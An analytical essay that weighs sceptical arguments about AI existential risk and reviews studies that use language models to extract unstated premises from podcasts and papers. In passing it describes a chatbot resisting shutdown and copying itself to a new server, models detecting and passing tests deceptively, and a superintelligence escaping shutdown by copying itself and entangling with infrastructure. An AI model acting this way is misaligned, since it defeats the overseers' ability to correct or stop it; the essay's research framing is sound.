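Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence does not supply its own goals. They define intelligence as the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built the urge to survive into even the simplest nervous systems. On their account, AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, so they can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador think people link intelligence with dominance only because humans descend from quarrelsome primates. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that the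 wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The argument depends on the premise that only evolution can give a thing drives. Edge's *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* explicitly states that only a fully Darwinian process can give a creature purposes of its own. *The Selfish Machine* says optimists infer from this that people might have to fear an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy but not one they built themselves.

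Zador and LeCun test the idea that intelligence brings a lust for power by changing the species. This is a good test, and the idea does badly. But few worried researchers rely on that idea. They rely on instrumental convergence, and power can be useful to a machine that has no lust for it, just as elephants eat farmers' crops without wanting to rule anybody. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, gave this answer when a reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked whether Anthropic's chatbot Claude has a survival instinct. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals it was given.

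Hinton told a story about a chatbot and concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". But the chatbot had been told to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered, and the set-up also described how it might copy itself onto a new server. His argument that survival helps with most goals is stronger than this example, but it has a gap, because a system that also cares about stopping when asked has a reason to stop.

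An experimenter could distinguish between these possibilities by announcing a shutdown either before or after a task is finished, without telling the system that nothing else matters. A system with something like a survival instinct would resist both shutdowns. If survival is only a subgoal, the system would resist only the shutdown that comes before the task is finished. Zador and LeCun should expect the system to accept both.

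The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the same appeal more bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is not alive and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". But a heat-seeking missile isn't alive either, and it still follows its target. A toaster seems harmless mainly because it cannot perceive or plan anything. Earlier in the essay, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion. The writer Alan Jacobs, in his annotations to the essay, calls this a bait and switch. If a program can behave compassionately without being alive, another program can behave ruthlessly without being alive.

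### Only ourselves to blame

Zador and LeCun end by saying that even in the worst case the robots will remain under human command, and people will have only themselves to blame. Swoboda and colleagues call a fuller version of this idea the Argument from Human Frailty. Its first premise is that AI can threaten human existence only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation. The second is that, if so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings, which they already have other reasons to do. The last is that there is therefore little need to spend much on superintelligence or AI takeover scenarios.

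Swoboda and colleagues find the last premise unsupported. Somebody may have to study how a takeover could happen to know which human failings matter most. They also doubt the first premise, because researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous once others combine their results. A defender can reply that combining results without enough thought is a human failing, but then every technological disaster comes from human failings, and we would learn nothing about AI from the premise.

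They add that people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong about it. The argument is useful because better regulation and more careful companies would reduce many risks whatever the machines are like, but it gives no reason to think these measures would be enough.

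### Too clever to misunderstand

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing all humans is wrong. Steven Pinker has a similar view of what intelligence involves. This view is appealing because a machine able to outwit humanity should be able to work out that nobody who orders paperclips wants the planet turned into them. But it assumes that a system that understands what people meant will act on it, and the earlier example of the con man casts doubt on that assumption.

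Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a version that doesn't need this premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine a robot that is told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has behaved well with less, so an over-literal system would fail long before anybody put it in charge of something important. The argument applies to any system, however intelligent and whatever its motives.

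This argument depends on early tests revealing the fault. In the robot story the fault is obvious and immediate, and it does little harm. The same essay includes an example where none of this was true. The health-software company Epic had a sepsis-prediction tool that looked very accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had in effect been using doctors' own diagnoses.

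Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why hospitals adopt complex AI slowly. But it also shows that a system can pass its early tests and then fail when it is used for important work. The sepsis tool had no ability to deceive anybody, and a system that could detect when people were testing it might pass even more easily.

Narayanan and Kapoor know this objection and accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to help detect deception, and put further defences between the system and the world. Writers who are worried about AI risk doubt that detection will keep improving as fast as deception. Companies could collect evidence on this by planting faults in test models, recording what share their testing teams find, and checking whether that share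 falls as the models become more capable.

### Somebody would switch it off

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, was asked about an AI that wipes out humanity. He replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that they would then turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was saying that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.) Pinker advises simply not building an all-powerful doomsday computer. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in Noema in 2023 that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and would therefore want to preserve them, just as people need the plants that produce their oxygen.

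Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. People can intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions.

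Swoboda and colleagues do not trust the checkpoints that come after the machine exists. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people, break into weapons systems, and copy itself to many places. It could become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do serious damage. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system before building it, and then all agree not to. They mention that no leading lab stopped when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023. (Uuk works for the institute.)

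Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. This definition almost guarantees that the off switch fails, just as the human is almost certain to lose in the chess analogy. People might well catch a system only slightly better than they are at some of these things, so Schmidt's question is reasonable when asked about such a system, though naive when asked about a superintelligence.

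The sceptical conclusion, that people are able to prevent a catastrophe, is also weaker than it first appears, because the people calling for a pause believe it too. To count against the worry, the argument needs a further premise, that people will use the opportunities they get.

People sometimes do stop AI systems that cause harm. Regulators revoked the licence of the self-driving-car company Cruise, which then fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. Many people blamed recommendation algorithms for harming society, and the companies could have changed or switched them off at any time. Instead, competition from TikTok pushed the companies to rely on the algorithms more, and regulators were slow to act. A car crash usually has an obvious cause, while researchers still disagree about what social media did. People are therefore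 more likely to stop an AI system whose harm is sudden and easy to trace than one whose harm is gradual and disputed.

The comparison with plants is less reassuring than it sounds, because people depend on plants for oxygen but still cut down forests, often to grow plants they prefer. Similarly, an AI system's dependence on humans would protect only as many humans as it needed, and only while it needed them.

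Organisations could test part of Schmidt's intuition with drills. A bank or hospital would switch off all its AI systems without notice and record how long the shutdown took and what stopped working. If the drills became slower and more expensive each year, it would be less safe to assume that somebody would pull the plug in time.

### Safety has always caught up

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is a "normal" technology, meaning that it will develop much as electricity and the internet did, not that it is unimportant. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products, and they argue that most of the benefits and dangers come with adoption, which takes decades. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their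 buildings first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Slow adoption gives defenders time to respond. Companies in the American garment, meatpacking, steamboat and mining industries competed by neglecting safety until regulation penalised it. Exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated trading probably contributed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the best defences to work no matter who or what is attacking. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can catch fraudulent messages from any author. Defenders can also use AI. Google has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software.

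This is the best supported of the sceptical appeals. Its stated premise, which others leave out, is that AI is similar enough to past technologies for well-established patterns to apply unless there is specific evidence to the contrary.

Their examples still need varying. In most of these industries, safety rules came after people had died. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, nobody considered safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Societies have usually recovered from dangerous technologies, but this is reassuring only if society can recover from the first disaster. Nuclear technology can be used to argue for either side. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI accidents with those in nuclear power, where countries suffered the effects of their own carelessness and had little reason to race. Nuclear weapons, however, did produce an arms race. Narayanan and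 Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so somebody could accept all of it and still worry about military AI.

They would reply that slow adoption keeps the early disasters small. Their case therefore depends on slow adoption, and they name the rate of adoption as a key thing to watch. When they wrote in 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and a clear case of it would weaken their position a good deal.

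They also made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They warn that many persuasion tests are too easy. In one, the most that people stood to lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity. If a fair test showed AI far ahead on either task, it would be harder to believe that people with AI tools can always keep up with AI systems, an assumption their view of control relies on.

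### Doom that never came

Andreessen writes that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He recommends the Pessimists Archive, which collects past warnings about new inventions. He concedes that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear. But readers can easily draw the stronger conclusion that people who predicted disaster were always wrong, so people who predict disaster from AI are wrong too.

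In the margin of his copy, Jacobs asks whether anybody has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology, and if so, where they are in the archive. Nobody can tell from a collection of failed warnings how often warnings fail. The argument works equally well against optimists, because past promises of a technological paradise failed too, and Andreessen makes a new one in his essay.

The track record of human extinction predictions is weaker evidence than that of other predictions, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. It still has some value, since smaller catastrophes would have left witnesses.

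In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff uses the record of inventions that once seemed threatening, none of which caused extinction, to estimate the chance that the next one will. He starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard way to express near-ignorance about a rate. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next is 0.5 / (*n* + 1). His estimates range from 6.33%, which corresponds to about seven broad categories of invention, to 0.61%, which corresponds to about eighty separate inventions.

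A sceptic can fairly object to the starting point, which gives each frightening invention a 50% chance of ending humanity before any evidence comes in. Freitas-Groff agrees that the result depends heavily on this choice. He avoids the problem in another calculation, which estimates how dangerous such inventions could be without making the clean record very surprising. The chance of surviving all eighty or so would have been only about 1% if each had carried a 5.5% chance of causing extinction, but about 45% if each had carried a 1% chance. So the record is strong evidence against a high risk from each invention, but it cannot distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk or show whether AI is a typical invention.

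### Who benefits from the fear

Andreessen also questions motives. He divides people who worry about AI into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who will profit, such as chief executives who want regulation to keep out new competitors. Other critics say that talk of extinction helps technology companies avoid regulation. Each claim could be true of some companies or rules, but they can't both be the general explanation. On the other side, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also questions motives, saying that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People may well believe a true claim for a bad reason.

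The complaint about avoiding regulation is part of what Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. Its first premise gives four effects of talk about existential risk:

- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves;
- companies steer public debate towards future risks;
- politicians concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.

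The second premise is that if talk about existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, and they usually played down their products' risks. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Judging by search data and funding, interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while existential risk was getting more attention. Swoboda and colleagues still allow that some distraction is possible, because the two kinds of risk sometimes call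 for different work.

The last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because interest in present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would compare legislatures that took up existential risk at different times, to see whether hearings and laws on bias or privacy fell behind soon afterwards.

The Distraction Argument is about how much attention each problem deserves. Even if it is sound, it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is, so it cannot show that the danger is small.

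### Extraordinary claims and the burden of proof

Carl Sagan popularised the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Andreessen applies something like it when he asks people who worry about AI for a testable hypothesis and a way to know that danger is getting close. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without evidence. They add that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

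An extraordinary claim is one with a low probability before considering the evidence. That probability depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes, and the table gives his average for each over fifty years. The last column shows how strong the evidence would have to be to raise that average to 10%, measured by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not.

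| What AI is compared with | What the estimate measures | Average | Evidence needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly capable species | Share of other species that die out because of it | 6.69% | 1.5 times |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that the next one causes extinction | 3.94% | 2.7 times |
| Existing AI systems | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0.0718% | 155 times |
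| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.00539% | about 2,100 times |

The claim is hardly extraordinary to somebody who thinks of AI as a new species, but very extraordinary to somebody who groups it with asteroids and supernovas.

None of these averages is reliable. The figure for species falls from 6.69% to 0.524% if one uses a weighted geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one. It also draws on cases such as the large animals that disappeared soon after humans arrived, so it has the same weakness as the gorilla story, which assumes that AI would relate to people as people relate to animals. However, Freitas-Groff thinks AI is likely to do more damage than an asteroid, because an asteroid does not pursue anything.

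Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that it at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to get a high or low number. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any of the comparisons are good enough, since we can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether anybody will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities are useful alongside other tools, because people can track who turns out to be right.

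If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no suitable reference class, sceptics cannot use one to call the danger extraordinary either. Yet *AI as Normal Technology* starts from past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they take only general patterns from history, such as slow adoption, and no probabilities. But a default that stands until specific evidence overturns it has much the same effect as a low probability.

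Sceptics can reasonably reply that everybody needs some default. A government can't treat every imaginable disaster as a serious possibility until somebody disproves it, or anyone could demand anything by describing a bad enough disaster. It also needs a policy in the meantime, even if that policy is to leave AI alone. Past technologies are a natural starting point, because AI is a technology that companies build and sell. Freitas-Groff says that this may be the reference class where AI most obviously belongs. But on his figures this class gives a starting estimate of a few per cent, which is too high to justify dismissing the danger, and he gets that estimate only by using a prior that many sceptics would reject.

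The burden of proof for believing something also differs from the burden for acting on it. A court can acquit somebody without showing they are innocent. Similarly, a government may lack justification for a ban even if the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about freedom concerns when a government may restrict people, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the risk.

Even if AI is an ordinary technology, the burden of proof doesn't always fall on people who worry about it. Medicines are ordinary too, and a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. How much evidence people should have to provide depends on what they are asking for. Narayanan and Kapoor support research on risks, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, because these would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal. They ask for much more evidence before a government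 bans the open release of models, since a ban would harm many people.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative in the same sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and they kept measuring until they could rule that out. Andreessen is right to ask people who worry about AI what evidence would prove them wrong, but he never says what would change his own view that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Narayanan and Kapoor do better, because their predictions about forecasting and persuasion could turn out to be false.

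## Finding unstated premises in papers, interviews and open letters

Grace wrote out the argument for worrying about AI risk by hand, and Swoboda and colleagues did the same for three arguments for scepticism. The work is slow, and a few readers have to decide which version of an argument to examine and which missing premises to add. Language models can now do much of this work for hundreds of speakers, so researchers can study which kinds of premise people tend to leave out and which kinds they disagree about.

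### Extracting arguments from a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. The interviews usually last two or three hours, and the guests include leading figures on both sides of the dispute over AI risk. They treat each opinion as a conclusion supported by a chain of premises, and sort the premises into five types. Their examples come from LeCun, Andreessen, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman.

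| Type | Role in the argument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Sets the meaning of a term | Claims that nobody can test are religious speculation, not science (Andreessen) |
| Factual | Describes the present or the past | A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible (Yampolskiy) |
| Forecast | Predicts something without explaining it | Superintelligence will emerge gradually, through slightly smarter systems (LeCun) |
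| Causal | Links a cause to an effect | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive AI attacks, like a spam filter (LeCun) |
| Evaluative | Calls something good or bad | Contact with real people is better than contact with AI (Huberman) |

Recording how the premises fit together helps to identify the decisive ones. LeCun, for example, gives three separate arguments for his conclusion about catastrophic risk, so refuting one does not refute the other two.

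Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek, did each step separately. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their work with the source and wrote the final version. The models first summarised what each guest had said about AI, leaving out the host's remarks. They then extracted conclusions and premises from the summaries and marked each premise as explicit or implicit. To find the implicit ones, they looked for anything else the argument would need, assuming the speaker meant it to be coherent. An ordinary computer program checked the format, for example that every premise had one of the five types, and returned faulty outputs for correction.

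The analysis produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and 76% of them depend on at least one implicit premise. Speakers leave only 5% of their forecasts and 9% of their facts unstated, but they leave out about a third of their causal premises, 39.7% of their definitions and 42.5% of their value judgements. Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers leave out definitions and values because they think them obvious. If so, definitions and values are the places to look for intuitions. An unstated premise may still have good support, though, because a speaker who skips it in an interview may have defended it at length in a book.

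Pessimistic conclusions have slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average against 5.47. Koçak and colleagues wonder whether pessimists on the podcast felt they had to argue harder, as one would expect if people think the burden of proof lies with pessimists. Within a topic, the two sides use much the same mix of premise types, such as values and predictions.

To check the extraction, two doctoral students wrote out the arguments in 30 of the summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. They accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found no invented content. However, models had also written the summaries, and the students did not check the chains against the interviews. An earlier version of the system found only 109 chains in the same 30 summaries, so figures such as 76% may depend partly on how finely the models divide up what people say.

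### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

Next, the models compared opposing arguments, including those of guests who had never met. On existential risk, Koçak and colleagues paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same person. In 82% of the remaining 9,182 pairs, the models judged that nobody could hold both conclusions. They then looked for contradictory premises and separated root disagreements from derivative ones. A derivative disagreement would disappear if the speakers settled the root disagreement it depends on.

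If people were equally likely to disagree about any premise, each type's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises. The table shows how much these shares differ for existential risk and for the separate debate about whether AI will take people's jobs. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
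|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts make up 39% of the premises but 66% of the root disagreements. People disagree about current facts only half as often as the number of factual premises would suggest, and less than expected about values too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had opponents work together for months, also traced the dispute more to forecasts than to values.

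The models recover many unstated values, which makes a study of what people say less likely to miss conflicts over them. They found one such conflict in a third debate, about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion-app company Replika, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Huberman does not dispute her measurements, but he disputes whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good she should be measuring. Values and definitions made up a larger share of the disagreements in that debate than of the premises, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

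The low figure for facts is harder to interpret. Speakers tend to choose facts that they expect listeners to accept, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. The comparison also counts only contradictory claims about the same thing. An optimist who cites aviation's safety record and a pessimist who cites software bugs do not contradict each other, even though their choice of facts may be what divides them.

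Some of the labels are also doubtful. When Andreessen argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, he must also assume that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. The models correctly supplied this premise but labelled it factual, even though it depends on the choice of reference class. Moving premises like this out of the factual column would probably strengthen the main finding.

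The pairs also combine interviews held up to eight years apart, so some apparent disagreements about the future may be between people who had seen very different AI systems.

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal stories on each side. The most common story on the worried side, told by 12 guests, is that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans. On the optimistic side, ten guests said there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and six arguments relied on the claim that designed machines lack evolved drives. These counts reflect who appeared on one podcast and what they chose to talk about, so they are not evidence that a story is true. Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether any premise is true.

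### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Comparing LeCun with Yampolskiy shows how the method works on a single pair. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He expects engineers to build systems as smart as a cat first and add guardrails as they work up. He compares this to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining designs for decades, without a general theory of safety. He also expects many groups to have AI, so good systems can fight rogue ones.

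Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence permanently is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. Permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more. Mathematically checking software can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that modifies itself can store parts of its code where nobody is checking.

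The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were roots:

- whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable;
- whether the history of countermeasures tells us anything about risks that allow no second chance.

The other four, including the clash between turbojets and perpetual motion, depend on the first. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues conclude that a dispute that is hard to pin down in conversation comes down to three researchable questions.

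This is a real advance on two analogies, but reading the arguments by hand shows that the two conclusions are compatible, which the models' analysis left out. Someone can believe both that airlines manage the risk of crashes well and that nobody can guarantee there will never be another crash. To contradict LeCun, Yampolskiy needs the premise that anything short of a permanent guarantee leaves an unacceptable risk. He does say that existential risks allow no second chance, but that is true only of a failure that destroys humanity, and most software bugs do not.

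This premise depends on whether the yearly risk of a fatal failure falls as engineers learn or rises as the systems become more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk stays at 0.1% a year. The chance of surviving a thousand years is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero over longer periods. If the risk instead starts at 0.1% a year and halves every decade, the total risk over all future time is only about 2%. Neither case guarantees survival, but the second is much closer to what LeCun means by manageable. Developers could look for early evidence of whether the risk is falling by recording how many serious failures get past every safeguard in each generation of models, and how hard it is to undo the damage.

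### Assumptions in academic papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 and used a coding sheet to record how the paper defined AI and risk, how it treated time and probability, and which economic, institutional and social conditions it discussed.

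Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define AI by comparing it with people, often through the Turing test or games in which a human plays a machine. They think this presents people and machines as rivals from the start. Other papers define the dangerous kind of AI by consciousness or self-awareness. One states that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues also found bold claims about accelerating growth with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

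Some of these assumptions matter more than others. Consciousness plays no part in the general argument that Grace set out, so a paper that depends on machines becoming conscious may be weak without doing much harm to that argument. Neglecting companies and infrastructure is more serious. If an AI system's power depends on its place in society, as Grace suggests, a paper that ignores companies and infrastructure has probably left out a decisive premise.

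Bareis and colleagues note that most of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries, but their review excludes these because they expected peer-reviewed papers to be better argued. It therefore leaves out much of the most influential work making the case for worry, including Grace's essay. Bareis and colleagues also did not search similarly for tacit assumptions in papers that treat AI as an ordinary tool.

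They also bring their own premises. They argue that speculation about catastrophe hinders regulation of the harm AI does now, and they want attention to shift to how companies and institutions use AI today. This resembles the Distraction Argument, which Swoboda and colleagues found largely unsupported. They call some of the omissions "strategic ignorance", which suggests a motive, while Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. They also write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen dismisses the danger as a category error.

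Their findings may still be true. A second team that takes existential risk seriously could code the same 81 papers, to see how much the reviewers' views affected the coding. Both teams could then use the same questions to code a sample of sceptical papers.

### Is intelligence a quantity that can keep rising?

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he thinks debates reward clever put-downs, but stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". He also complained that people who propose these scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power and extrapolate it from animals to people to machines until it becomes omniscience. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that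 solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point these models will exceed human intelligence. He wrote that one could quibble about the word, but "common-sensically it's true". He said that his argument needs nothing more complicated.

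Both arguments do need more, as the table shows.

| Whose | Premise | Type | Stated? | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Newer GPT models are more intelligent than older ones | Factual | Yes, as common sense | Let sceptics choose the tasks, and see whether the newer model wins on nearly all of them |
| Alexander | Later models will keep improving | Forecast | Yes | Record predictions before each release and score them |
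| Alexander | Nothing is likely to stop the improvement below human level | Forecast | Partly | Look for important tasks on which several generations level off below human experts |
| Alexander | "More intelligent" means the same thing for a model and a person as for two models | Definitional | No | Check whether one overall score predicts results on new tasks for both people and models |
| Pinker | An intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others | Factual | Yes | Train a model on one skill and see whether unrelated skills improve |
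| Pinker | The pace of experiments limits how fast a system can gain knowledge | Causal | Yes | Give AI and human teams the same problem and count the experiments they need |
| Pinker | A dangerous superintelligence would have to be close to omniscient | Causal | No | List the abilities that each scenario requires and test systems on those |
| Pinker | Many specialised abilities will not add up to a superintelligence | Causal | No | Give one system a long project that requires many different skills |

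Alexander's first premise seems obvious because GPT-6 does at least as well as GPT-3 on practically every task. If somebody scores both models on many tasks, multiplies each score by how much the task matters, and adds up the results, GPT-6 gets the higher total whatever weights the person chooses. But the intuition weakens if one changes the pair, as Dennett recommends. GPT-6 would easily beat a good plumber on some tasks and lose on others, so whether it is more intelligent than the plumber depends on the weights. Robbins (2026) raises this problem by asking "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical commentary.

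Alexander can avoid this difficulty without a scale of intelligence, because a system that did everything important at least as well as any person would rank ahead of people however the abilities were weighted. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Pinker about this possibility in 2022, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker replied that people easily forget how hard even one of these tasks can be, such as driving, and that nobody has much reason to copy a whole human when they could build a good tool for each job.

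This disagreement began over a definition, but it is about a forecast. If Pinker and Alexander agreed on which tasks machines would do better than people, and when, they would have little left to dispute about intelligence. So the dispute over the word looks derivative, in Koçak and colleagues' sense. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview by Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane similarly suggests that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments that people should be having.

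Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He points out that researchers once collected more than 70 expert definitions of intelligence, and no two quite agreed. This is a fair challenge, but people can measure something before they can define it. They used thermometers long before they understood heat, and the readings were useful because different thermometers agreed. We can check the assumption about intelligence in the same way, by seeing whether different tests of it agree.

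People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor *g*. Alexander says that researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, and that the AI models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in these skills. Pinker accepts *g* as a measure of differences among people, but he told Aaronson that it is like a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but that doesn't explain how engines work or show that anybody could build a "supervehicle".

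Comparing successive models can't show whether their skills share a cause. Each generation gets more data, computing power and engineering, which could improve all the skills together even if they had separate causes. Similarly, new cars have better engines and better sound systems than old cars. A better test would be to train several copies of one model further, each on a different skill, and measure how well each copy does on unrelated tasks. Alexander should expect the copies to improve on the unrelated tasks too, while Pinker should expect them to improve mostly in the trained skill.

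Alexander's argument also depends on AI improving enough to pass human level. A series of scores such as 50, 75 and 87.5 can rise forever without reaching 100, so "each model is better than the last" does not imply that any model will pass human level. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect that to happen just below human level. By itself, not knowing where a ceiling lies is weak evidence that it is high. Aaronson gives a better reason, which is that the width of the birth canal and the body's limited supply of energy restricted the size of the human brain but do not restrict a data centre, so it would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped at the best that physics allows.

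Pinker's premise about experiments is his strongest. He and Aaronson had discussed it earlier in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, also published on Aaronson's blog. Aaronson imagined a simulated Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster than the real one. Pinker answered that this would not make science a thousand times faster, because particle accelerators and clinical trials would still take as long as they do now. He added that there are so many possible theories that searching through them a thousand times faster would hardly help. Aaronson replied that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before it was sped up. This is a good answer to the point about searching, but not to the point about clinical trials.

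MIRI also accepts that experiments would slow a superintelligence down, so the disagreement is about how much. Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is strong evidence that models keep improving, but since mathematics doesn't require laboratory experiments, it doesn't show how quickly an AI system could learn biology or build new weapons.

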